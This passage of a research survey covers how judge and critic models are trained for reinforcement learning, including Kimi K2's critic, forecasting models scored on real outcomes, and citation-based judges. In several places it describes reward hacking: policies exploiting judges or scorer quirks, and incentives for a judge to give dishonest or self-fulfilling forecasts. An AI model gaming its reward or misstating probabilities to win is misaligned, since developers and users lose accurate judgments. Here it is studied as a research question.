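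Although the answer key covers only final answers, the model also became better at finding faulty steps. It caught 57.3% of them, up from 31.6%, in a test labeled by another language model. So a yes-or-no reward can teach a judge some real checking if it has to work through the steps before giving its verdict. But a lucky guess still earns the full reward, and the trained model missed more than half of the wrong answers.

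*OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes guessing harder by requiring evidence. Its judge decides whether an image matches its description and, if it doesn't, draws a box around the fault. A judge that guesses "no" is unlikely to guess where the fault is as well. A program compares the judge's box with the correct one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover, so two boxes of equal size that overlap by half score 1/3.

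At first the judge received the reward for its box only if its verdict was also right, so a weak judge seldom learned anything from the boxes. Splitting verdicts and boxes into separate exercises worked better. A model already trained on yes-or-no rewards scored 0.650 on a benchmark of such judgments. Further training raised its score to 0.661 with the combined reward and to 0.668 with separate exercises. These gains are small, and some may come from the extra training rather than the boxes. The method also needs someone to supply the correct boxes. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed set of images and did not train a policy alongside the judge.

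### Critics that learn from task scores

Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps, such as buying a product on a website. Here developers can reward a critique for its effect. In ECHO, the system that Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *No More Stale Feedback*, the policy attempts a task and an outside scorer rates the attempt between 0 and 1. A critic writes eight critiques of it, and the policy tries again with each one. If the score moves from s₀ to s₁, the critic's reward is

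r = log[ (1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁) ]

An improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29, because the last few faults are the hardest to find. The critic and the policy update together, and freezing the critic lowered the final score on all four benchmarks. In a simulated science laboratory, the score fell from 82.9 to 68.6, below the 79.1 the policy reached with no critic.

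A critic can't earn this reward by guessing a verdict, because the critic doesn't give verdicts. But it learns to do whatever raises the outside score, including exploiting any quirks of the scorer.

A critic can adapt to task outcomes without changes to its weights. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) keep a list of written criteria for an agent's behaviour. In every round, a language model checks the agent's attempts against the criteria without knowing which attempts succeeded. The criteria that best predict failure move up the list and guide the next changes to the agent's tools and instructions. Criteria that stop being informative are dropped. On unseen tasks, the agent averaged 53.7%, compared with 49.2% for the best competing method.

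### When a program can already check the answer

A co-trained judge is hard to justify if developers only want a more accurate reward on problems with an answer key. Cooper gained half a point over its checker. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points by calling an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model whenever the checking program rejected an answer, which increased training time by 25.7%. When they fine-tuned that model to recognise correct answers, it did better in tests, but the policy learned to exploit it and most of the gain disappeared. Fixing the program may be easier still, especially if a full stop is causing the errors.

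A judge is more useful when it provides something the program can't. RL Tango's judge marked individual steps, and its policy gained about nine points. ECHO's critic gave the policy feedback on what to change. But such feedback doesn't always help. Xu and colleagues also tried using their model's step-by-step scores to reward its reasoning and saw no robust gain.

Developers may also want the judge to grade work that no program can check, such as essays, or to grade whole proofs, where a correct final answer isn't enough. They then use the problems with answer keys to train the judge, and its accuracy on those problems matters less than whether it can also grade this other work well.

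## From checkable to uncheckable tasks: the critic in Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI relied on this kind of transfer when it built Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion parameters, released in July 2025. During reinforcement learning, K2 ranked its own answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story. It became a better judge by training on tasks like mathematics and programming, where a program could check the answers. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the method.

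### The loop

K2 is both the policy and the judge. In the second role, its developers call it the critic.

1. Before reinforcement learning starts, the developers train K2 on public and in-house preference data so that it begins as a competent critic.
2. The policy writes several answers to an open-ended prompt.
3. The critic compares the answers in pairs, using written criteria called rubrics, and ranks them.
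4. The policy updates on the critic's ranking.
5. The policy also answers checkable prompts, and the critic trains on those answers using the results of the checks.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat throughout the run. Some rubrics describe the general values Moonshot wants in an assistant, and others are meant to block reward hacking. Human annotators wrote a further set for particular kinds of instruction. The critic may weigh a rubric against its own judgment unless the developers have made that rubric mandatory.

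The developers write that step 5 "grounds its more subjective judgments in verifiable data". They say that the critic keeps adjusting its standards as the policy changes, and that progress on checkable tasks improves its judgment on uncheckable ones.

The labels in step 5 depend on the truth, arrive quickly, and cover what the current policy writes. But they cover only its answers to checkable prompts. If the policy starts writing a kind of bad story that the critic rates highly, none of these labels will change. The method works only if what the critic learns from mathematics also makes it a better judge of stories.

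The word "verifiable" is also slightly too strong, because models do some of the checking in Moonshot's collection of verifiable tasks. A language model checks instructions that a program can't, and a trained judge finds unsupported claims. The main text does not specify which tasks are used to update the critic or how the checks become labels.

The main text also doesn't include an experiment that isolates the effect of step 5, which would take a second run with the same rubrics and preference data but no critic updates. The developers report good results, but only for the finished model. K2 won 85.0% of its comparisons on a creative writing benchmark, while the best of six competitors won 72.8%. Users of a public site for comparing chatbots ranked it fifth overall and first among open models. Any part of K2's training could have produced these results, including the preference data from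 step 1.

Even a run without step 5 might not settle the question, because practice at solving problems can also improve a model's judging. In SPARK, which also used one model for both roles, about two-thirds of the improvement in judging came from training on the problems alone.

### Solving a problem and judging an answer to it

Skill doesn't always carry over even from solving a problem to judging answers to the same problem. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, measured how often several models gave the wrong verdict on problems they could solve:

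gap = P(wrong verdict | the model solves the problem correctly)

The gap ranged from 14.9% to 35.2%. In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. A model with 7 billion parameters solved this correctly. But when it had to judge two answers, it approved one that had halved the 4 to get (2, 2) and marked down the correct one.

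When the researchers put the right answer in the prompt, judging accuracy rose to around 95% for all the models tested. So a judge often fails because it doesn't solve the problem, or doesn't use what it has worked out.

Sun and colleagues therefore trained their judge, also called S2J, to solve each problem before comparing the two answers. The reward was 0.5 for solving the problem correctly and 0.5 for the right verdict. On three sets of checkable questions, this reduced the gap from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding only the verdict reduced it to 30.4%. Rewarding only the solution made the model a worse judge, with a gap of 44.5%. This result is hard to reconcile with SPARK's and suggests that getting better at solving problems doesn't guarantee better judging.

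### Correctness and human preference, scored separately

To find out whether a judge has improved on uncheckable tasks, researchers need a test that scores them separately from checkable ones. The benchmark PPE has a part for each. In one, the judge chooses between right and wrong answers to questions from mathematics, science, programming and similar tests. In the other, it predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Random guessing scores about 50% on both.

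Three judges from 2025 have scores on both parts. None was trained alongside a policy, so their scores can show whether the skill transfers, but not whether it lasts when a policy is being trained to get higher scores from the judge.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 22,000 artificial pairs of answers. About 5,000 paired a correct answer to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. The other 17,000 started from real chatbot prompts, and a model produced the worse reply by altering the prompt and answering the altered version. No person labelled any of the pairs, but the chat pairs do contain information about quality, since the better reply is the one that answers the question the user asked.

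*CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used a broader mixture of data. It included public datasets for training judges, many with human labels, and verdicts on exam answers that the researchers checked against a key. It also included pairs of chat replies in different styles, where a large language model picked the winner.

S2J's 20,000 pairs come from mathematics, general knowledge questions with checkable answers, and human preferences. Sun and colleagues added these sources one at a time, so their experiment is the closest available test of the Kimi claim. They also ran CompassJudger-2 on PPE. The table gives each judge's accuracy, in percent, before and after training.

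| Judge | Training data | Correctness | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 8 billion parameters | Artificial pairs from chat and mathematics | 54.7 → 59.2 | 56.4 → 60.3 |
| J1, 70 billion | The same | 65.7 → 72.9 | 65.9 → 66.3 |
| CompassJudger-2, 7 billion | Human labels, answer keys and a model's choices | 56.7 → 58.0 | 60.4 → 64.8 |
| S2J, 7 billion | Mathematics only | 56.7 → 62.8 | 60.4 → 54.7 |
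| S2J, 7 billion | Mathematics and checkable knowledge questions | 56.7 → 63.1 | 60.4 → 59.8 |
| S2J, 7 billion | The same plus human preferences | 56.7 → 65.5 | 60.4 → 64.3 |

With checkable data alone, S2J improved by about six points on correctness but did not improve at predicting human preferences. With mathematics alone, it got clearly worse at predicting them. The broader set of checkable questions recovered most of that loss, but only the human labels made the judge better at predicting preferences than it was at the start.

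These are single training runs, and Sun and colleagues tested on at most 512 examples from each benchmark subset. With so few examples, the difference between 60.4 and 59.8 is too small to distinguish from chance, and a real gain of two or three points could have gone unnoticed. The drop to 54.7 is harder to attribute to chance.

In J1, the smaller model improved by about four points on both correctness and preference. The larger one gained 7.2 points on correctness but only 0.4 on preference, which is within the margin of error even with some 10,000 pairs. More than three-quarters of the training prompts came from chat, so the smaller model's gain on preference isn't evidence of transfer from mathematics. The larger model's results do show that a judge can get much better at judging correctness while getting hardly any better at predicting what people like.

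CompassJudger-2 shows the opposite pattern on PPE, where it gained mostly on preference. On JudgeBench, another test of correctness, it rose from 23.2% to 63.1%. One likely reason for the difference is that JudgeBench scores often count a verdict only if the judge gives it in both orders of the two answers. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first would do very badly on such a test, and would improve a lot if training removed that bias. Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark of open-ended questions, on which their judge rose from 57.1 to 60.5. The benchmark takes the majority verdict of three language models as correct, so it doesn't measure human preference. They did not test the judge without its checkable data.

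More recent results from other judges are no more encouraging. In *RM-OPD* (2026), a judge trained by reinforcement learning on a mixture of domains that did not include chat scored 58.1% on chat, compared with 59.4% before training. The paper's proposed method, which trains specialist judges and then combines them, reached 61.0%. On creative writing, the combined judge beat the judge trained on the mixture by 5.3 points at finding the best of several answers but lost by 2.8 points at comparing two, so its advantage there isn't dependable.

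### The same question for policies

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide better-controlled evidence about policies. They trained copies of one 4-billion-parameter model with the same algorithm and number of prompts, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. They then measured how often another language model preferred each copy's replies to open-ended prompts over a reference model's replies.

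| Prompts | Source of the reward | Win rate on open-ended prompts | Accuracy on a mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 4.3% | 71.6% |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 29.9% | 79.8% |
| Questions from many subjects | Answer key | 35.1% | 77.6% |
| Questions from many subjects | Judge of human preference | 47.8% | 78.6% |
| Chat | Judge of human preference | 61.2% | 79.2% |

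Training on mathematics with an answer key greatly raised the win rate, so some of the benefit carried over to uncheckable tasks. The model had not been trained as an assistant, so part of the gain may simply be that it learned to answer the question and stop. But the gains soon levelled off. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts won only 30.3% of the time. With the same training questions, drawn from many subjects, replacing the answer key with a judge of human preference raised the win rate by almost 13 points.

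Transfer in the other direction was much stronger. The policy trained on chat never received a reward based on an answer key, yet it did about as well in mathematics as the one trained on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong judge of human preference may have learned something about correctness, since people tend to prefer right answers. An answer key contains no information about tone or how much detail a reader wants.

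### What could transfer and what could not

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates a judge's verdict into two steps. The judge first perceives how two answers differ, for example which is clearer or more detailed, and then decides how much each difference matters. The researchers asked 21 language models to compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate qualities.

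When two judges disagreed about which answer was better overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of comparisons of single qualities. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two replies about exercising at home. All 19 found the second reply more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the first more insightful.

Cao and colleagues model a judge's overall choice as

P(judge prefers A) = σ( b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … )

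where each d records which answer has more of some quality, each w is the weight that the judge gives that quality, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, as it did for OpenAI's verifier.

Suppose reply A is more insightful, so d₁ = +1, and reply B is more specific, so d₂ = −1. With b = 0 and made-up weights of 0.8 for insight and 0.5 for specificity, the sum is 0.3 and the judge prefers A with a probability of 57%. A second judge that detects the same two differences but has the weights swapped gets a sum of −0.3 and prefers A with a probability of 43%.

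Checkable tasks could plausibly improve the values of d. A judge that has learned to redo a calculation or compare a claim with its source can do the same for any calculations and claims in an essay. Judgments of factual accuracy have room for improvement. When judges disagreed overall, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for which was more harmful.

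Consistency is another skill that doesn't depend on any standard of quality. Before training, the smaller J1 model changed its verdict on 44.1% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. Training lowered this to 36.8%, or to 28.7% with an extra reward for consistency. Whitehouse and colleagues measured this on questions with right answers, but the skill isn't specific to such questions.

An answer key can't settle the weights, such as how much insight should count relative to specificity, because it gives an answer the same label however it is written. People's standards also vary with the setting. The preferred answers tended to be wordier in one dataset that Cao and colleagues studied and less wordy in another. Training a judge on more math problems would not help it decide which standard applies to a given user.

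Training on checkable tasks might even make the judge worse at weighing different qualities. If only correctness predicts the label, the judge may learn to ignore everything else. This would explain why S2J got worse at predicting human preference after training on mathematics alone, although Sun and colleagues did not test the explanation.

However, learning the weights takes fairly few human labels. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's perceptions fixed and fitted new weights to the labels in each dataset, which raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. In a separate test on three datasets, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256 labels. A developer could therefore use checkable tasks to make a judge more careful and a few hundred human labels per type of task to set its priorities. During training, the developer would have to keep checking that the weights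 still work on the policy's new answers.

On this reading, K2's standard of quality comes from its preference data and rubrics, and the checkable tasks at most help the critic apply that standard carefully. This claim is more modest than the one K2's developers make, and more believable. Even so, careful application may not add much. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) had a judge model apply written criteria to tasks such as peer review and votes on stories. Replacing that judge with others of 12 to 27 billion parameters changed the results by a few hundredths at most. If the rubrics leave out some of what people value, a more careful critic won't add it.

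### Reference answers and borrowed opinions

One alternative to transfer is to make more tasks checkable. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) used exam questions in subjects such as medicine, law and economics, with reference answers written by experts. A simple program could check answers to fewer than half of the questions, because the reference answers were often phrases or whole sentences. But large language models that saw the reference answer agreed closely with each other about which answers matched it. The researchers used the verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter model to train a judge a tenth of that size, on 160,000 answers that a policy had written during its own training. This method lets a judge learn from something close to ground truth on more tasks, but not on tasks such as writing a short story, for which no expert could write a reference answer.

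Another option is to use a different model's opinion as the standard. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, August 2026) trains a critic alongside a writer without any checkable tasks. Both start as the same 8-billion-parameter model. The critic writes four critiques of a draft, and the writer revises the draft once for each. A frozen 120-billion-parameter judge then reads the draft, critiques and revisions, and scores each critique from 1 to 10. A critique scores high only if it found a real weakness, the writer acted on it, and that aspect of the text improved.

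The researchers trained the critic on these scores. They then trained the writer to prefer its revisions to its first drafts, using pairs in which the same large judge rated the revision higher. They repeated this process for three rounds.

The writer's score on a writing benchmark rose from 72.3 to 76.7. It reached 76.0 with a critic that trained only against the original writer, and 75.4 when the large model wrote the critiques itself. The content of the critiques mattered. In a test with no further training of the writer, revising a text with a critique of that text added 2.8 points, while using a critique of another text added 0.6, less than revising with no critique.

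ECHO also rewarded its critic for the effect of its advice, but an outside scorer measured success at the task. Here, a language model's preferences ultimately determine what counts as success. Kim and colleagues compared the judge with a model from another company, and the two agreed on 77.9% of the pairs where both had a preference. This agreement rules out some quirks of a single model, but not preferences that language models share and people don't.

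A small test with human readers is more reassuring. Three students compared texts for 50 prompts without knowing which system wrote them. In 36 cases the majority preferred the writer whose critic had kept training, in 5 they preferred the writer with the earlier critic, and 8 were ties. The students were not expert editors, but a margin that wide is very unlikely to be chance. So the judge's opinion was good enough for three rounds. But the judge is frozen, and a longer run could still expose its weaknesses.

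### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test of the Kimi claim would start with four copies of one model as judges. The policy would be a separate model, so that practice at solving problems couldn't by itself improve the judges.

- One copy gets no further training.
- One trains on checkable tasks with the correct labels.
- One trains on the same tasks with the labels shuffled, to show how much comes from mere practice with the format.
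- One trains on the same number of expert labels for open-ended answers, to show how much improvement was possible.

Experts then compare pairs of open-ended answers, such as essays or pieces of advice, and all four judges try to predict the experts' choices. The experts should record factual and logical errors separately from their overall preference. In half of the pairs, one answer should contain such errors, and in the other half neither should. If only careful checking transfers, the judge trained on checkable tasks will beat the untrained one on the pairs with errors but not on the error-free pairs. An improvement on the error-free pairs would be evidence for the stronger claim that the standard itself gets better.

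The test has to be larger than S2J's. If two judges disagree on a fifth of the pairs, a good chance of detecting a real difference of two percentage points requires about 4,000 pairs. Several experts should label each pair, because how often they agree limits how well any judge can do.

The second stage is to train a policy against each judge on open-ended prompts and then repeat the expert comparison on the policy's new answers, because a judge can pass a fixed test and still be a poor training target. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages, reports training a policy against a judge that had been compared only with labels from other models. On tasks that called for English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the policy often just copied the source text. Taking 30% of the prompts from checkable tasks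 did not fix the problem, and the released model omits this round of training. The checkable tasks changed the policy's rewards but not the judge's training, so the result doesn't test K2's method. It does show that including checkable tasks in the same run is not enough to prevent such failures.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) has a similar second stage, in which researchers assessed judges by evaluating the policies trained against them. It used a stronger language model as the gold standard, whereas this experiment would need experts.

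The last comparison is the one missing from the Kimi report. Two runs start with the same policy and the same judge, which has already been trained on checkable tasks. In one run the judge stays frozen, and in the other it keeps learning from the policy's latest answers to checkable prompts. If the experts' ratings of the open-ended answers fall just as far in both runs while the judges' scores rise, the updates did nothing to stop reward hacking on tasks that no program can check.

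## Waiting for events: forecasting models scored on what happened

Nobody can know today whether a court will strike down a law next spring. By summer the ruling will be public, and neither a judge model nor a human labeller will have influenced it. Labels taken from such events depend on the truth and extend well beyond mathematics and programming, but they arrive late. So far, researchers have mainly used them to train models to forecast.

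### Future-as-Label

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to estimate the probability of events in the news. They fix a cutoff date and generate a yes-or-no question about something that should be settled after it. One question in a later dataset, built the same way, is whether the US government will announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The cutoff for that question is January 15.

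The policy reads only articles published by the cutoff, reasons about them and gives a probability. A separate frozen model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, reads later news and records whether the event happened. It doesn't receive the forecast, so the policy can't learn to influence its labels. It still gets some labels wrong, though the researchers discard questions it can't settle with confidence.

All the events were over before training began, but they happened after Qwen3-32B's own training data ended, so it could not simply remember them.

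The reward is the logarithmic score, which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. For a forecast p, it is log p if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it didn't. The policy makes four forecasts for each question, and these four form one group for computing advantages.

### Why an honest probability scores best

If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.9 receives a penalty of 2.30 and a forecast of 0.6 receives 0.92. The higher forecast receives the smaller penalty if the event happens. The last column of the table gives the average penalty when the true chance is 60%.

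| Forecast | Cost if the event happens | Cost if it doesn't | Average cost at a true chance of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.98 |

The same holds for any true chance q. The average reward for a forecast of p is q · log p + (1 − q) · log(1 − p). It is highest when q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which happens only when p = q. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast does better on average than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse.

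Some reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the forecast, p, and the outcome, y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. At a true chance of 60%, the average penalty would be 0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p, or 0.6 − 0.2p, so the best forecast would be 100%. Squaring the distance fixes this and gives the Brier score, (p − y)², which is strictly proper. The Brier score never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit.

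In theory, then, either rule should produce honest forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model, each on one of five proper scoring rules. The copy trained on the logarithmic score was the best calibrated, and the one trained on the Brier score was slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. The two were almost equally accurate overall.

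### What the training achieved

*Future-as-Label* used 5,120 training questions. The most independent test used 293 questions that people wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus. On these, the policy's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better), compared with 0.211 for a model seven times its size without this training. The policy's calibration error, the average gap between its forecasts and how often the events happened, fell from 0.218 to 0.104.

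These gains are large, but they started from poor scores, since a forecaster that always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. Some of the improvement may come from learning that most of the events in such questions don't happen. In the dataset for the scoring-rule comparison, only 28.5% of the test events happened, so a constant forecast of 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The untrained model scored 0.186 and the Brier-trained copy 0.165. The model seems to have learned more about how confident to be than about which events were likely, since calibration error roughly halved while the measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.725 to 0.751.

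*Future-as-Label* comes from researchers at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells models trained this way and calls the method its "core proprietary methodology". Mantic, another forecasting company, reports a similar result in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines. It trained a model on about 10,000 resolved questions, using the Brier score because the logarithmic score made training less stable. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general-purpose models in the comparison.

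### Waiting for tomorrow: FutureWorld

Training on resolved events removes the delay. The outcome is already known, so the current policy gets its reward as soon as it makes a forecast. The main danger is leakage, in which the policy reads information from after the cutoff. This is harder to prevent if the policy searches the web itself. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, needed several layers of filters to keep later pages out of their policy's searches.

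In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by asking about events that had not happened yet. Each evening at 20:00, their system issues about 500 questions, such as whether the next day's high in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. The policy searches the web and makes four forecasts per question, which the system stores. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards (negative Brier scores) and updates the policy.

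Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters trained this way for eight days. Han and colleagues then tested each day's version on the same 500 new questions, and accuracy and calibration generally improved from day to day. However, the policy could find betting odds in its searches, so it may partly have learned to look up other people's forecasts.

On average, 35.65% of outcomes were not available at the scheduled time, and the system discarded those questions. Discarding them wastes forecasts and may skew the training data, because postponed and cancelled events are more likely to drop out. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

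### When a forecaster is a judge

In these experiments the forecaster is the policy, and its score comes directly from outcomes. A forecaster acts as a judge when it predicts whether someone else's plan will succeed or whether their answer will prove correct. The probability it gives for success is then the score for that plan or answer, and the eventual result is the label.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which of two machine-learning ideas would do better on a given benchmark. The labels came from published leaderboards. The model was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The test ideas were not in the training set but came from the same years, so the main test measured judgment of unfamiliar ideas more than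 foresight. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports 63.6% accuracy for a similar system and suggests using it as a reward model.

Such a judge can train on an archive before the run starts, but the archive has no labels for the ideas the policy then invents, because nobody has tried them. Training on resolved events worked for the Indian tariffs because the government's decision didn't depend on what the policy wrote. A new plan has no result until someone carries it out, so a co-trained judge can't avoid the delay.

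### The policy moves on

Suppose the policy updates once a day and a plan takes 90 days to succeed or fail. The judge's newest label is for a plan from 90 updates ago. The label is still true, but the policy may no longer write plans like that one, and the judge's newer mistakes go uncorrected. Ackermann and colleagues' method of reweighting old comparisons could help, but it gets noisier as the policy changes.

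Developers could use only outcomes that arrive quickly, as FutureWorld does. They would then depend on the kind of transfer Moonshot hoped for in Kimi K2, in this case from forecasting tomorrow's weather to forecasting next year's results. Signs of success such as a paper's citations arrive sooner than a final verdict on the paper's worth, but they only approximate that verdict.

Another option is to learn more from each outcome. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the policy forecast the same event on several dates before it resolves, each time with the information available by then, and scores all the forecasts once the event resolves. The policy's Brier score fell by about 14% on each of two benchmarks.

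### Luck

Luck affects whether a plan succeeds, so a judge that gives a plan a 70% chance may be exactly right even if the plan fails. Among 100 plans that each have a 70% chance, the share that succeed will typically differ from 70% by four or five percentage points through luck alone. It therefore takes roughly a hundred results to distinguish a judge that is right to say 70% from one that says 70% when the true chance is 60%.

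Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 to measure how luck affects training. One copy of a small model trained on the correct answers. For a second copy, Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance and replaced it with 0 or 100 using a single weighted coin flip. A third was rewarded only for using the right format. After 512 examples, the first copy got about 75% of the problems right and the third got 67.5%. The coin-flip copy averaged 65% over several runs, no better than the copy trained without any answers.

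Levy also trained models on the outcomes of real events, and they ended up answering 50% to every question. Prices on the betting site Polymarket worked better as labels. A price is available immediately and depends much less on luck than a single outcome does, but it reflects a crowd's opinion, so a judge trained on prices would also learn the crowd's mistakes.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy said that a flaw in the training algorithm weakens the results with outcomes. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, had found the flaw in a widely used method that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, a group might contain two forecasts, 0.8 and 0.9, for an event with a true chance of 80%. Under the logarithmic score, the 0.9 forecast scores 0.12 higher than the other if the event happens and 0.69 lower if it doesn't, so on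 average it scores about 0.04 lower (0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.69 ≈ −0.04). After the division, the forecast with the higher score gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however large the gap between them. The 0.9 forecast's advantage then averages 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so the policy learns to be overconfident.

When Bereket and Leskovec trained a model to predict the results of gene experiments, removing the division reduced its calibration error from 0.29 to 0.04. *Future-as-Label* and Mantic also leave it out. But the division pushes forecasts toward 0 and 1, so it doesn't obviously explain why Levy's models settled on 50%.

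Luck makes individual labels misleading, but it doesn't favour any kind of plan, so its effects average out with a sound algorithm and enough events. The errors of an answer-checking program don't average out, because it rejects the same formats every time.

### Plans that nobody tries

Plans that nobody carries out never get a label. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In the usual example, a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan.

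*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly retraining can go wrong when outcomes are known only for the people a model selects. Its example has two types of people, whom we can treat as loan applicants. Type A makes up 90% of them and type B 10%, and all of them would repay. The model estimates the chance of repayment as σ(w) for type B and σ(−w) for type A, where w is a single weight that can't be negative. With everyone's results, the best setting is w = 0, which gives both types a 50% chance. But if w starts slightly above zero and the bank lends only to people with at least a 50% chance, it sees results only for type B. They all repay, so retraining pushes w as high as it can go. At w = 5, the model gives type B a 99.3% chance and type A 0.7%.

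A more flexible model could approve type B without marking down type A, but it would still have no results for type A. Likewise, if developers carry out only the plans that a judge rates highly, they will discover when it accepted a bad plan but not when it rejected a good one.

This can be expensive to fix. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could pick the most promising 3 of 16 proposed AI experiments. Their 2,653 past results had taken an average of 65 hours each on a high-end AI chip. When experiments take that long, few developers would run the other 13 just to check the judge.

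Selective labels can reward dishonesty. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has 10%, and developers carry out whichever the judge rates higher. An honest judge gets plan A carried out and has an average Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A judge that puts plan A at 5% and plan B at its true 10% gets plan B carried out and averages 0.09, because B's failure is easy to predict. Nobody tests the false forecast about plan A. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes a known remedy, giving every option some chance of being chosen at random, but notes that people often can't commit to trying a sufficiently bad option.

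### Forecasts that change the event

The theory of proper scoring rules usually assumes that a forecast has no effect on the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what happens when it does. In one example, a newspaper publishes an AI model's forecast of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the true chance becomes

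f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

When a model forecasts a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, the true chance given that forecast equals the forecast, so f(p) = p, but none of these forecasts gets the lowest average Brier loss. A forecast of 10% has an average loss of 0.09. A forecast of 100% raises the true chance to 94.6% and has an average loss of only 0.054, so a model that minimised its average loss would announce that a bank run is certain.

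A judge of plans could have the same kind of influence if a low forecast led people to put less money or effort into a plan. The danger depends on how the judge is trained. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some methods, including repeated retraining on the outcomes that earlier forecasts produced, lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts because each update treats those outcomes as fixed. The danger is greater when reinforcement learning rewards the judge for the whole chain of events that follows its forecast.

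Developers could carry out a small random sample of plans without showing anyone the judge's forecasts. The sample would include plans that the judge would have rejected, and the forecasts could not influence the results. This would be practical for minor software changes, but not for a medical treatment that the judge forecasts will harm patients.

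## Citations as a late verdict: Scientific Judge

A research idea can take years to prove its worth. For older papers, much of that wait is over because other scientists have had time to cite or ignore them. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (March 2026, since revised), Tong, Li and colleagues trained a judge, Scientific Judge, on this citation record. They then used it to train Scientific Thinker, a policy that proposes new research.

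### 720,341 pairs of papers

Raw citation counts would be poor labels, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and papers in some fields are cited more than in others. Tong and colleagues therefore paired papers from the same subfield and with similar dates, drawing on 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to the end of 2024. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. For example, a pair with 100 and 75 citations does not qualify, because the difference is only 25% of the higher count. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

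The judge reads both titles, abstracts and dates, reasons in writing, and predicts which paper has more citations. It makes eight attempts at each pair, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The researchers define a paper's impact as the total citations it is expected to ever receive, but they have to stop counting at some date. The newest papers in their tests had been public for only about seven months, so labels based on these counts favour work that attracts attention quickly.

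### Results on real papers

A verdict counts as correct only if the judge picks the right paper in both orders of the pair, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%. The table shows the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter version.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
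| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and on social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

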